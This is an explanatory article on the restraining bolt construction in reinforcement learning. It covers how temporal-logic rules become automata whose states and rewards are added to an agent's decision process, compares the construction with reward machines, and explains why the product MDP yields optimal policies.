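# Restraining bolts in reinforcement learning: the construction and its optimality theorem

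## A learning agent and a rule-giver that observe different things

A restraining bolt is an add-on that steers a reinforcement learning agent towards obeying a rule that the agent's own sensors cannot check. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to the numerical rewards that follow. The bolt monitors the same world as the agent through separate sensors, tracks how far the agent has satisfied the rule, and adds reward when the agent satisfies it. Giuseppe De Giacomo, Luca Iocchi, Marco Favorito and Fabio Patrizi, computer scientists at Sapienza University of Rome, proposed the device and named it after the restraining bolt in Star Wars, which the official Star Wars databank describes as a small cylinder that droid owners install to keep a droid to the behaviour they want.

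*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) motivates the idea with a service robot at a party. The robot senses its own position and the locations of drinks, snacks and people. It can move, pick things up and hand them over, and it earns a reward for each delivery. With only that reward, it learns to carry one item to any person by the shortest path. It cannot tell guests apart or remember who has received what.

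The host also wants every person to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. Checking this rule requires each guest's identity, age and list of items received. The bolt has all this information, perhaps from a commercial face-recognition service, as the four researchers suggest, but the robot has none of it.

### Decision processes, policies and value

A feature of the world is a function from complete states of the world to a set of values, such as numbers, labels, or true and false. Examples are the robot's x-coordinate, the number of cups on a tray, and whether a particular guest is under 18. Neither the robot nor the bolt has access to the complete state of the world, and each observes only the values of the features on its own list.

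The values of the agent's features at one moment make up the agent state, written s. Most of reinforcement learning models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function Tr and a reward function R. For each state and action, Tr gives the probability of every possible next state. R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to the step from s to s′ by action a. If the robot drives forward from square 12 and its wheels slip one time in ten, Tr gives probability 0.9 to square 13 and 0.1 to square 12. If it hands over a cup at an occupied table, R might give 10.

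"Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state s′ depend only on the present state s and action a, not on how the robot reached s. De Giacomo (2018) summarizes this as "history does not matter" in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, the slides of a talk he gave before the paper of the same name came out. Whether the property holds depends on what the state includes. If the robot's state included its square but not the direction it faces, "drive forward" from square 12 would lead to different squares depending on the last turn. Adding the heading to the state restores the Markov property. The restraining bolt also relies on adding information to the state.

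A policy tells the agent what to do. In its simplest form it assigns an action to each state; in general it may also look at past states and actions. To compare policies one needs a measure of how well each does over time, and the usual measure is the expected discounted return. In the notation of *PlatoLTL* (2026), a paper on training one agent for many tasks stated in temporal logic, the value of a policy π from state s is

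V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over everything that chance may do while the agent follows π, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. It also makes sooner better than later. With γ = 0.999, the setting De Giacomo and colleagues used in their runs, a reward of 10 that arrives at step 20 adds about 9.8 to the value at the start; with γ = 0.9 it would add about 1.2. This is enough to explain why the unrestrained robot settles on the shortest path, since a longer route brings the same delivery reward with a heavier discount.

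An optimal policy is one with the highest achievable value. Every discounted MDP considered here has an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state, so an agent in a true MDP can act optimally without remembering the past. Reinforcement learning is the task of finding a good policy, ideally an optimal one, when the learner initially knows S and A but not Tr or R. The learner acts, observes the resulting state and reward, and uses these samples to improve its policy.

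The party rule does not fit this scheme. Suppose a robot holding a glass of juice stands at the table of a guest, Anna. The host wants the robot to give her the glass if she has not had a drink yet, but doing so breaks the rule if she has. The agent state and the action are the same in both cases, but the reward should differ. No function R(s, a, s′) can express this, because the reward depends on a part of the history that the robot's features leave out.

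### Two records of one world

In De Giacomo and colleagues' setup, the world passes through a sequence of complete states. At each one, the agent's feature extractor reads off the agent state s, and a separate device belonging to the bolt reads off a set of true-or-false properties called fluents, such as whether a particular guest at a party is a minor or has received a snack. The truth values of all the fluents at one moment form a fluent configuration, written ℓ. The same history of the world therefore produces both a sequence of agent states and a sequence of fluent configurations. The agent's original reward depends on the agent states, and the bolt's extra rewards depend on the fluent configurations.

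For simplicity, the construction assumes that the agent and the bolt have no features in common. An agent that shared some of the bolt's features would only have more information. The same split occurs in Breakout, the video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent's state contains the positions of the paddle and ball and the ball's direction of movement, while the bolt registers which bricks remain. The rule is that the columns of bricks must be cleared from left to right, and the agent has to follow it without any information about the bricks.

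The construction does not specify how the two lists of features are related. The robot's designer and the authority that imposes the rule may never have met. De Giacomo emphasizes in his slides that a bolt cannot rely on the internals of the agent it controls, and that the agent's designer did not build the agent with a bolt in mind. The bolt has no model of the agent or of how the world responds to actions. It can only evaluate a sequence of fluent configurations after the fact.

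The problem is then to find a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of the agent's own rewards and the bolt's. The bolt's rules are formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens, and each formula carries a reward. The bolt uses a finite automaton, a simple machine that changes state as new configurations come in, to track how far each formula has been satisfied. The policy may depend on the agent states and the automaton's state q, the only signal from the bolt, but not on the fluents.

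The stated aim is that the agent should conform "as much as possible", which allows for two kinds of failure. The agent may be unable to do what the rule requires, or the bolt may offer too little reward for doing it. Since the rule enters only as reward, an agent that learns well will break it if doing so earns more.

### Why the world supplies the link

The older tradition of knowledge representation describes the world in logical axioms and derives conclusions from them. In that tradition, someone would have to connect the two vocabularies explicitly, and De Giacomo and colleagues call this connection the "glue". For the party, it would include statements such as "if the robot releases a cup at table 4 and Anna is sitting there, then Anna has received a drink". Every action and every fluent would need such statements, and whoever wrote them would have to understand both the robot's internals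 and the host's concerns.

Reinforcement learning makes this unnecessary. The robot acts, and the world moves from one complete state to the next. Both extractors read the new state, the bolt updates its automaton, and the robot receives its new agent state, the new automaton state and the sum of the rewards. Any connection between cups at tables and drinks in guests' hands already affects what the robot receives, so the robot can learn from samples without a description of that connection. For this idea, the four researchers cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that a robot can often use the world itself in place of an internal model of it.

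In the simulated party, people sit at tables in fixed, known positions. Suppose a child always sits at table 4. The robot can earn the bolt's reward on evenings when it brings juice to table 4, but not on evenings when it brings wine there, so after enough evenings its policy sends no wine to that table. The robot has no representation of age, but it can use the table instead because the two are correlated in this environment.

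If the guests change seats every evening, the robot can no longer infer anything about age from table 4. It can still reasonably learn to keep the rule by serving everyone juice. But if the rule changes so that adults must have wine, the robot's own state doesn't help it choose a drink. An automaton that tracks only whether the robot has broken the rule doesn't help either, because it registers a mistake only after the robot has made it.

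In his slides, De Giacomo asks what relationship must hold between the agent's features and the bolt's for the agent to learn an optimal policy. He answers "None!", explaining that the agent will learn anyway to comply as far as it can. The 2019 abstract is more careful and refers to "general circumstances". The slide is right that learning can proceed without a stated relationship, but the resulting policy may not keep the rule well, as the robot with the shuffled guests shows. De Giacomo also acknowledges in the slides that a learner able to read the bolt's fluents would in general arrive at a different policy.

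Without the glue, a model of how the agent's actions affect the fluents, De Giacomo and colleagues cannot guarantee that the agent will obey the rule during or after training. "You can't teach pigs to fly", they write, and a rule-giver who may pick any features and any formula can easily ask for something the agent cannot do. Proving that a finished policy keeps the rule would require writing the glue and then running a formal verification method such as model checking.

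The separation has mostly practical benefits. Rule-givers can reuse one bolt across agents and fit different bolts to the same agent. The robot can also stay simple, because it can follow a rule about people's faces and ages without the cameras or software needed to detect them.

### From goals to bolts

The idea quickly went through several versions, and the changes affect what the theorem says. A July 2018 version by the same four researchers was about "goals". The agent ended each episode with a stop action and then received the rewards for satisfied formulas. The researchers sought a policy that depended only on the history of agent states, and they stated that an optimal one would be guaranteed to satisfy the goals.

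By the time of De Giacomo's talk on 29 October 2018, the construction was called a restraining bolt, and the guarantee that learned policies would satisfy its rules was gone. The slides give "Not necessarily!" as the answer to whether the policies will surely do so. They still define a solution as a function of agent states alone, but in the learning method they describe, the agent chooses actions using both its own state and the automaton state. The definition and the method are consistent only if the agent's own history always determines the automaton state, which is not always the case. For example, a record of the robot's positions does not show that the last glass of wine went to a minor.

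The conference paper, published in July 2019 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, removes the mismatch by including the automaton state in the definition, so that a solution may depend on the whole history of automaton states and agent states together. *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020), a four-page summary published in April, describes the agent's features as low-level, possibly raw sensor data, and the bolt's as high-level symbols. It adds that the agent needs only one extra variable, such as an integer, to receive the automaton state from any bolt. For the proof of the theorem it refers the reader to the 2019 paper, so both publications depend on the proof given there.

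Later papers tend to describe the bolt as a way of adding rewards and leave out the two separate observers. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, define a restraining bolt as a collection of temporal formulas with rewards attached. Their own variant punishes violations of social, legal or ethical norms instead of rewarding compliance. To combine a bolt with an MDP, they require both to use the same labelling function, which maps the agent's state and action to the propositions that hold. The agent's state and action therefore determine everything the rule mentions. In the party example, the robot's state would have to determine every guest's age. This set-up is sensible and avoids a good deal of trouble, but it gives up the unusual feature of the 2019 proposal, which let the agent and the rule-giver observe different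 things.

The name can also suggest more force than the method has. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis on safe and fair autonomous systems, lists restraining bolts as a popular approach to safe reinforcement learning and describes them as "restricting unsafe behaviour". The Star Wars device does restrict behaviour, but the reinforcement learning method never blocks an action. It changes the rewards the agent receives, and the agent learns from them how to act.

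### The claim

Under the 2019 definition, a solution may depend on the entire history of automaton states and agent states. Such a solution is hard to learn because the number of possible histories grows with every step. De Giacomo and colleagues construct an ordinary MDP whose states are pairs (q, s) of the current automaton state and the current agent state. They claim, as a theorem, that an optimal policy for this MDP is also optimal for the restrained agent. If so, the agent can ignore earlier states and use any standard learning algorithm.

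The theorem guarantees optimality only among policies that have no access to the fluents, so the robot may do worse than one that could check ages. The proof depends on showing that, under an optimal policy, the expected return from a given pair (q, s) is the same for every current fluent configuration. When the robot is at Anna's table with a glass of wine, her age must therefore make no difference to its expected return for a given automaton state.

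## What the bolt consists of and what it sends the agent

The automaton state q in the pair (q, s) comes from the bolt, which computes it from its own sensor readings and the rules it carries. De Giacomo and colleagues define a bolt as

RB = ⟨L, {(φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ)}⟩.

L is the set of possible fluent configurations. With k fluents, it has 2ᵏ members, one for each assignment of true or false to the fluents. Each φᵢ is a temporal formula about sequences of configurations, and rᵢ is the reward the bolt gives when a sequence satisfies φᵢ.

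How the rule-giver divides a rule into pairs affects the incentive. If the party's host writes one formula per guest, the robot earns a reward for each guest it serves correctly. If the host joins these formulas into one, the robot earns the reward only if it serves every guest correctly.

A smaller example than the party shows how the parts work together. A corridor has three cells. Cell 0 contains a badge reader, the agent starts in cell 1, and cell 2 is a lab. The agent observes only the number of its cell. It can move left or right (moving left from cell 0 leaves it where it is), and it earns 1 on entering the lab, which ends the episode. The lab's owner wants visitors to use the badge reader first and installs a bolt with two fluents, *badge* and *lab*. *Badge* is true whenever the agent is at the reader, and *lab* is true whenever the agent is in the lab. The bolt has one formula, for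 "eventually badge, and then eventually lab", with reward 1. In this corridor the cell number determines both fluents, but the agent is not told this.

### Formulas over finite traces

The rules are about finite sequences of configurations and are usually written in LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite traces. LTLf has the same syntax as the linear temporal logic that Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for programs that run for ever. Its formulas combine true-or-false statements about the fluents using "not", "and" and two temporal operators, next and until. The other operators are abbreviations for combinations of these.

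| Formula | Name | True at position i of a trace with n positions when |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ | next | i < n and φ is true at position i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some position j from i to n, and φ is true at every position from i to j − 1 |
| ●φ = ¬○¬φ | weak next | i = n, or φ is true at position i + 1 |
| ◇φ = true U φ | eventually | φ is true at some position from i to n |
| □φ = ¬◇¬φ | always | φ is true at every position from i to n |
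| Last = ●false | last | i = n |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first position. "Never give a minor wine" becomes □¬(minor ∧ wine). The lab owner's rule is ◇(badge ∧ ○◇lab), which means that the badge fluent is true at some position and the lab fluent is true at a later one. Without the ○, both could be true at the same position.

Next and weak next differ only at the end of a trace, but this matters in practice. Let *drink* be true at the moment the robot hands Anna a drink. One way to write "Anna gets exactly one drink" is

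¬drink U (drink ∧ ●□¬drink).

If Anna gets her drink at the last step, there is no next position. With ○ in place of ●, the formula would then be false, and the robot would lose its reward for a correct delivery. The bolt evaluates its formulas on the trace so far, so the present moment is always the last position and this problem comes up constantly. *Automata-Theoretic Techniques for Reasoning and Learning in Linear-Time Temporal Logics* (Favorito, 2022), a doctoral thesis by one of the bolt's four inventors, describes the same problem in business-process modelling, where the rule "no b directly after a", written with ○, fails on a trace that consists of a single a.

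Some familiar formulas also change their meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, □◇φ means that φ is true infinitely often. On a finite trace, it is equivalent to ◇(Last ∧ φ), which means only that φ is true at the last step, as De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The formula ◇□φ also reduces to this condition on a finite trace. A rule-giver who copies formulas written for infinite traces may therefore reward something quite different from what was intended.

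### What regular expressions add

LTLf cannot count steps in twos. No LTLf formula is true of exactly the traces with an even number of positions, and none can require the robot to report to the host at every second step regardless of what it does in between. De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, introduced LDLf, linear dynamic logic over finite traces, to fill this gap. It has two operators, ⟨ρ⟩φ and [ρ]φ, in which ρ is a regular expression, a pattern that a stretch of the trace may or may not match. The patterns have these parts:

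- a statement about the fluents, which matches one step on which it is true;
- ρ₁; ρ₂, which matches ρ₁ followed by ρ₂;
- ρ₁ + ρ₂, which matches either of the two;
- ρ*, which matches any number of repetitions of ρ, including none;
- φ?, a test that φ is true at the present position, which uses up no step.

⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch starting at the present position matches ρ and φ is true at its end. [ρ]φ means that φ is true at the end of every such stretch. The reporting rule becomes [(true; true)\*]report, because (true; true)\* matches every stretch with an even number of steps, including 0, whatever values the fluents take. Every LTLf formula can also be written this way: ○φ is ⟨true⟩φ, ◇φ is ⟨true\*⟩φ, □φ is [true\*]φ, and φ U ψ is ⟨(φ?; true)\*⟩ψ. The lab rule is ⟨true\*; badge; true\*⟩lab.

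LTLf can express the same properties of finite traces as first-order logic, which can quantify over positions, as in "there is a position x where badge is true and a later position y where lab is true". LDLf matches monadic second-order logic, which can also quantify over sets of positions. That is enough to express even length, because a trace has an even number of positions if there is a set of positions that contains the first, leaves out the last, and contains exactly one of every two adjacent positions. Over finite traces, monadic second-order logic has the same power as regular expressions and finite automata, so LDLf can express any rule that a finite automaton can check.

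De Giacomo and Vardi stress that the extra expressive power adds almost no computational difficulty. Deciding whether any trace satisfies a given formula, a sensible check before installing a rule, is PSPACE-complete for both logics. This means the problem can be solved with memory polynomial in the length of the formula, and is as hard as any other problem with that property.

### From a formula to an automaton

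For every LTLf or LDLf formula, there is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. A DFA has a finite set Q of states, with one initial state and a subset F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that maps each state q and configuration ℓ to a single next state δ(q, ℓ). It accepts a trace if reading the configurations in order takes it from the initial state to an accepting one.

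After each configuration, the method in De Giacomo and Vardi (2015), *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, determines what the rest of the trace must still do for the formula to be true. These remaining conditions are the states of the automaton. For example, ◇φ requires that either φ is true now or the rest of the trace satisfies ◇φ.

For the lab rule, the remaining condition at the start is the whole rule, ◇(badge ∧ ○◇lab). A configuration without a badge changes nothing. Once the badge fluent becomes true, the agent can finish by reaching the lab later, or by ignoring this badge, using the reader again, and reaching the lab after that. The algorithm keeps both possibilities, so it first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several next states for one configuration. The subset construction, a standard procedure, makes the automaton deterministic by treating each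 set of possible states as a single state. Here the set simplifies to ◇lab, because any trace that satisfies the whole rule also satisfies ◇lab. Once the lab fluent becomes true, no condition remains.

```
        no badge         no lab        anything
          +--+            +--+           +--+
          |  v            |  v           |  v
start --> (q0) --badge--> (q1) --lab--> ((q2))
```

The double brackets mark the accepting state. If badge and lab were true at the same moment, the automaton would move from q0 to q1, not q2, because the rule requires a later lab visit. The corridor never produces that configuration, but the automaton still has a transition for it because the bolt's definition covers all four configurations of badge and lab.

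The subset construction often produces more states than necessary. For □A, "A is always true", Favorito runs a version of it by hand and gets three states, two of which accept exactly the same continuations. Merging such duplicates gives the minimal DFA, which De Giacomo and colleagues use to define the signal q because it is unique.

The uniqueness of the minimal DFA follows from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957. Two partial traces are equivalent if every continuation makes both satisfy the rule or makes both fail it. A correct DFA must never put two inequivalent traces in the same state, because some continuation would then give the wrong answer for one of them. A minimal DFA has exactly one state for each class of equivalent traces, so any two minimal DFAs for the same rule differ only in the names of their states. The automaton therefore depends only on the rule's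 meaning, and the LTLf and LDLf versions of the lab rule give the same three states.

### How large the automaton can get

Translating a formula of length n can produce a nondeterministic automaton with a number of states exponential in n, and the subset construction can then increase that number exponentially again. The worst case is therefore doubly exponential, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states.

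Some rules need this many states. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) constructs a short formula about sequences of n-bit codes with a separator somewhere in the middle, which requires every code after the separator to have appeared before it. When the separator arrives, a DFA must be in a different state for every set of codes that could have come before, since each set allows different continuations. There are 2ⁿ codes and so 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets, which means 256 states for 3-bit codes and more than four billion for 5-bit codes.

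Most rules that a host or lab owner would write are nowhere near this bad, and the translation is far better behaved than the one for infinite traces. Favorito's tool Lydia turns LDLf formulas into minimal DFAs piece by piece. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) uses the Spot library and calls Spot's translation from LTLf state-of-the-art.

The bolt also does not have to build the whole automaton in advance. It can store the remaining conditions and update them with each configuration, so that it computes only the states the agent reaches. The synthesis tool ltlfsynt builds its automata similarly, labelling each state with a formula, according to *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026). Without the full automaton, however, the bolt may treat two equivalent states as different, and the agent would then have to learn the same behaviour twice.

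Rule-givers can also choose a different logic. De Giacomo and colleagues note that their results hold for several other formalisms that translate into automata, including temporal logics about the past. One of these, pure-past LTL, has operators for "yesterday" and "since". It can express the same rules as LTLf, but its translation to a DFA is only singly exponential, according to *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025). The lab rule can be stated naturally in pure-past LTL as "the agent has been in the lab, and before that it had used the badge reader".

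The possible size of the automaton is also a reason to generate it by machine rather than have a designer invent suitable extra features for the agent by hand. A DFA with 2 to the power 2ⁿ states needs around 2ⁿ true-or-false features to represent it, and De Giacomo and colleagues consider the manual approach "virtually impossible" except in very simple cases.

### One time step

When an action moves the world from wₜ to wₜ₊₁, the two extractors compute sₜ₊₁ and ℓₜ₊₁ from wₜ₊₁ at the same moment. Favorito counts this simultaneity among the strongest assumptions of the set-up. The bolt updates each formula's automaton, qᵢ′ = δᵢ(qᵢ, ℓₜ₊₁), and adds up the rewards rᵢ for all formulas whose automata are now in an accepting state. The agent receives sₜ₊₁, the new automaton states, and the sum of its own reward and the bolt's as a single number.

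In the corridor, the best sequence of moves is left, right, right.

| Action | Cell (s) | True fluents (ℓ) | Automaton state (q) | Agent's own reward | Bolt's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | none | q0 | – | – |
| left | 0 | badge | q1 | 0 | 0 |
| right | 1 | none | q1 | 0 | 0 |
| right | 2 | lab | q2 | 1 | 1 |

The agent is in cell 1 twice and should move in a different direction each time. With q0 it should go left to the badge reader, and with q1 it should go right to the lab. A policy that assigns one fixed action to each cell makes the same move both times. If that move is left, the agent shuttles between cells 0 and 1 and never earns anything. If it is right, the agent enters the lab without a badge and earns only its own reward of 1. If the policy also takes q as input, the agent can collect a total of 2, which is worth the detour unless it discounts steeply.

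The size of r also matters. Choosing it requires knowing the order of magnitude of the agent's own rewards, and De Giacomo and colleagues leave the choice of the exact scale out of their paper. If the lab's owner offered 0.001 instead of 1, even an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 would do better by skipping the reader.

In episodic tasks, the bolt can have a fluent, Done, that is true once the world has reached a final configuration. Including Done in a formula delays the reward until the episode ends. Each new episode starts a new trace, and every automaton returns to its initial state.

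### What stays hidden

The agent never receives the fluents, the formulas or the transition functions δᵢ. It receives the rewards rᵢ only as part of a sum, and it does not know the probabilities that govern the world. So it cannot work out in advance how an action will change q.

The bolt sends the agent the automaton state as an integer, without explaining what it means. According to Favorito, any encoding works as long as different states get different codes. The lab owner's bolt could number its states 0, 1 and 2, or 7, 40 and 3. With the second numbering, the agent learns to move left in cell 1 when the code is 7, without needing to know that 7 means "no badge yet".

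De Giacomo and colleagues add that passing on q "does not give away" the fluent configurations. This is true in that the bolt never sends ℓ itself, but how much q reveals about ℓ depends on the formula. Let *minor* be true when the guest in front of the party robot is under age, and consider the formula ◇(Last ∧ minor). It is true of a trace exactly when *minor* is true at the latest moment, so its minimal DFA has two states, one for each current value of the fluent. A bolt with this formula would reveal to the robot at every step whether it is facing a minor.

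The definition allows a rule-giver to do this deliberately, for example with a pair (◇(Last ∧ minor), 0), which gives no reward and only provides the signal. This would solve the problem of the robot whose guests change seats every evening, because the robot could choose between wine and juice before handing anything over. The choice of formulas therefore controls what the agent can observe as well as the rewards it receives.

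### The comparison with reward machines

The reward machine is the construction most similar to the bolt. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced it in 2018 and developed it further in *Reward Machines* (2020). *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) defines a reward machine as having a finite set of states U with an initial state u₀ and some terminal states, a set of propositions, a function δᵤ that gives the next machine state, and a function δᵣ that gives a reward. Both functions take the current machine state and the truth values of the propositions as input. Events such as the agent picking up coffee or reaching the office move the machine from state to state.

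Mathematically, restraining bolts and reward machines are almost the same. Any bolt is a reward machine whose states are the tuples (q₁, …, qₘ) and whose δᵣ adds up the rᵢ for the accepting automata. A bolt with LDLf formulas can also reproduce the rewards of any reward machine, using one formula for each distinct reward, because a finite automaton can always recognise the set of histories after which the machine gives a particular reward. LTLf formulas cannot do this for every reward machine. For example, they cannot describe one that gives a reward at every second step.

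Restraining bolts and reward machines differ in how much information the learner can use. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a programmer usually writes the reward function, then gives it to the agent as a black box. With a reward machine, the learner has the machine itself and the truth values of the propositions, so from a single step in the world it can calculate what would have happened in every other machine state. Suppose the corridor agent walks from cell 1 straight into the lab without a badge and earns 1. The learner can also calculate that the same step with a badge would have earned 2, and update its estimates for both situations. The 2018 algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines, uses the machine's structure, and the 2020 paper reports that techniques of this kind let an agent learn from fewer samples.

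The bolt sends the agent only the automaton state q and a numerical reward. Because the agent has neither ℓ nor δ, it cannot calculate what would have happened in a different automaton state. It has to enter the lab at least once after using the reader to find out that this earns more reward. De Giacomo and colleagues say their agent does not have to evaluate the formula itself, and they call this modularity the "main, and substantial" difference from the 2018 work. This is a fair description of the interface, though an ordinary learner that received only a reward machine's state and the reward would be in the same position. The separation also means the agent must learn how to behave in each automaton state separately, which can take a lot of experience when a rule has a large automaton.

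## Turning history-dependent rewards into an ordinary decision problem

Restraining bolts and reward machines both pair the state of the world with the state of an automaton, and the learner chooses its actions based on the pair. Why the pair is enough is easier to see when nothing is hidden, so that the policy and the reward formulas use the same complete description of the world. Planning researchers worked out this case in the 1990s, and De Giacomo and colleagues build their theorem on it.

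### Decision processes whose rewards look back

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) pointed out in *Rewarding Behaviors* that an MDP can reward only what its current state shows, while people often want to reward behaviour that extends over time. A modeller can add the relevant history to the state, but choosing it by hand is often difficult. They instead let the modeller attach values to formulas of a temporal logic that describes the past, for example to reward a robot for achieving a condition within k steps of a command. Their algorithm then works out the larger state space and returns an ordinary MDP.

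A non-Markovian reward decision process (NMRDP) has states S, actions A and a transition function Tr, as an MDP does, but its reward function R̄ assigns a number to a whole history of states and actions. The dynamics stay Markov. In the corridor with the badge reader, the agent's next cell depends only on its present cell and its move, but the bolt's reward for entering the lab depends on whether the agent has been to the reader.

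Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, brought this line of work up to date with logics over finite traces. Two of them are also inventors of the restraining bolt. They define the value of a trace as

v = R̄(h₁) + γR̄(h₂) + γ²R̄(h₃) + …,

where hᵢ is the history up to the i-th action. The value of a policy is the average of v over the traces it produces. Since there is no limit on the number of histories, nobody can write R̄ out as a table. Brafman and colleagues specify it with the same kind of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ) that the bolt later took over, and R̄(h) is the sum of rᵢ over all the formulas that h satisfies.

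Under this definition the agent receives rᵢ at every step at which the trace so far satisfies φᵢ, so how often it receives the reward depends on how the formula is written. Brafman and colleagues give formulas that reward the agent only the first time a goal is true, at every step from then on, or at most once every k steps. The lab owner's rule, "eventually badge, and then eventually lab", keeps giving the reward once it is satisfied, because every continuation of the trace also satisfies it. If the episode continued after the agent entered the lab, the bolt's reward of 1 per step would have a discounted total of 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. In the corridor the episode ends at the lab, so the agent receives the reward once.

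Brafman and colleagues also describe a version that rewards only complete traces. They add a stop action, after which no further action is possible, and make every reward conditional on having stopped. This can change the best behaviour, because the agent now has to make as many formulas as possible true at the same time and gets no reward for a formula that was true earlier but has since become false.

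A policy for an NMRDP can depend on the whole history. Standard MDP methods cannot search for a good one directly because they assume that rewards depend on the current state.

### The product

Brafman and colleagues convert the NMRDP into an MDP by translating each formula φᵢ into its automaton, with states Qᵢ, transition function δᵢ and accepting states Fᵢ, and running all the automata alongside the world. In the form that De Giacomo and colleagues use in 2019, the new MDP has the same actions as before and

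S′ = Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S

Tr′((q, s), a, (q′, s′)) = Tr(s, a, s′) if q′ᵢ = δᵢ(qᵢ, s′) for every i, and 0 otherwise

R′((q, s), a, (q′, s′)) = the sum of rᵢ over all i for which q′ᵢ is in Fᵢ.

Here q stands for the tuple (q₁, …, qₘ). The automata can take s′ directly as input because each state determines whether every proposition in the formulas is true. In the corridor, the cell number determines whether *badge* and *lab* are true. Under the transition rule, s′ has its usual probabilities, and q and s′ together determine q′, so every other q′ has probability zero. R′ also includes any ordinary single-step reward, such as the agent's own reward of 1 for entering the lab.

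In the 2018 paper, the automaton instead reads s, the state the agent is leaving, so it runs one step behind. When the corridor agent arrives at the reader, the automaton is still in q0, and it moves to q1 only when the agent acts again. The bolt's reward for the lab would also come one action after the agent enters, so the episode would have to last a step longer and the reward would be worth 0.9 instead of 1. A policy that observes s loses no information from this delay, since q and s together determine the automaton's next state. An agent that could not recognise the reader would learn about its visit one step late.

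Because the automata read s′, they never read the initial state. If the corridor agent started in cell 0, at the badge reader, and walked straight to the lab, the automaton would read only cells 1 and 2 and would never register the badge. In his thesis, Favorito fixes this by adding an artificial state before the first one, with a single action, start, that leads to the real initial state.

The size of the product matters because the computation needed to solve an MDP depends heavily on the number of states. Brafman and colleagues prove that if each automaton is minimal, no two tuples (q₁, …, qₘ) are interchangeable, as long as the formulas' rewards have to stay distinct. A modeller who adds a new rule therefore only has to minimise that rule's automaton and attach it to the product. Some pairs in the product never occur. The corridor has three automaton states and three cells, but the agent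 can reach only five of the nine pairs. For instance, it can never be in cell 0 with q0, because arriving there moves the automaton to q1. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011), Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues present a software platform for comparing such translation methods. Their own method generates states during the search, so it never creates unreachable ones.

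Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove also tried a different representation in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997). Instead of listing the states, they add true-or-false variables to the description of the world, such as "the agent has used the reader at some point". Each variable's next value must follow from the present values of the variables and the world's propositions. This can produce more states than necessary, but the solution method can ignore a variable wherever the best policy doesn't depend on it. In one of their examples, the agent is rewarded for delivering an item within five steps of an order. In bad weather any delivery may be too risky, in which case the time of the order doesn't matter.

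### Why the two problems have the same solutions

The product is useful only if solving it also solves the NMRDP. Bacchus and colleagues defined the equivalence this requires, and Brafman and colleagues adopt their definition. One function maps a state s to a starting state of the MDP by attaching the initial automaton states, and another maps any product state back to s by dropping them. The two problems are equivalent if their transitions and rewards match. If action a can take the world from s₁ to s₂, then from every product state containing s₁ it must lead to exactly one product state containing s₂, with the same probability. Matching histories must also earn the same reward at every step.

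The product preserves transition probabilities because its automata are deterministic. From (q, s₁), a move to s₂ can only lead to (δ(q, s₂), s₂), and the transition rule gives that move the same probability as Tr does. A nondeterministic automaton would allow several next states for the same move, and the construction would fail. The product preserves rewards because an automaton is in an accepting state exactly when the history so far satisfies its formula.

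Each history of the world therefore corresponds to exactly one history in the product, with the same probability and the same rewards. In the corridor, the history of cells 1, 0, 1, 2 corresponds to (q0, 1), (q1, 0), (q1, 1), (q2, 2). An agent that behaves the same way in both problems has the same expected return in both.

To follow a product policy in the NMRDP, the agent runs the automata on its history to compute q, then takes the action the policy chooses in (q, s). For example, "left in (q0, cell 1), right in (q1, cell 1)" becomes "in cell 1, go left if you have not been to cell 0 yet, and right if you have". *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) contains a very similar example, in which the best policy takes one action in a certain state until the agent first visits a target, and another action afterwards. Once the state includes the automaton's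 state, a policy with one fixed action per state does the same thing.

In the other direction, the sequence of product states contains the sequence of world states, so any policy for the NMRDP also works in the product if it ignores the automaton part. De Giacomo and colleagues state as a lemma that every policy for one problem has an equivalent policy for the other. This is correct only if policies for the product may also have memory. For example, a corridor agent that goes left twice and then right twice goes left the first time it is in (q1, cell 0) and right the second. A policy with one fixed action per product state cannot do this. De Giacomo and colleagues mention that the 1996 version of the lemma covered only optimal policies, for which this difficulty does not arise.

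The product is an ordinary discounted MDP, so it has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action for each pair (q, s), and no policy with memory does better. Every policy for the NMRDP has a counterpart in the product with the same value, so the optimal product policy, translated back, is optimal for the NMRDP.

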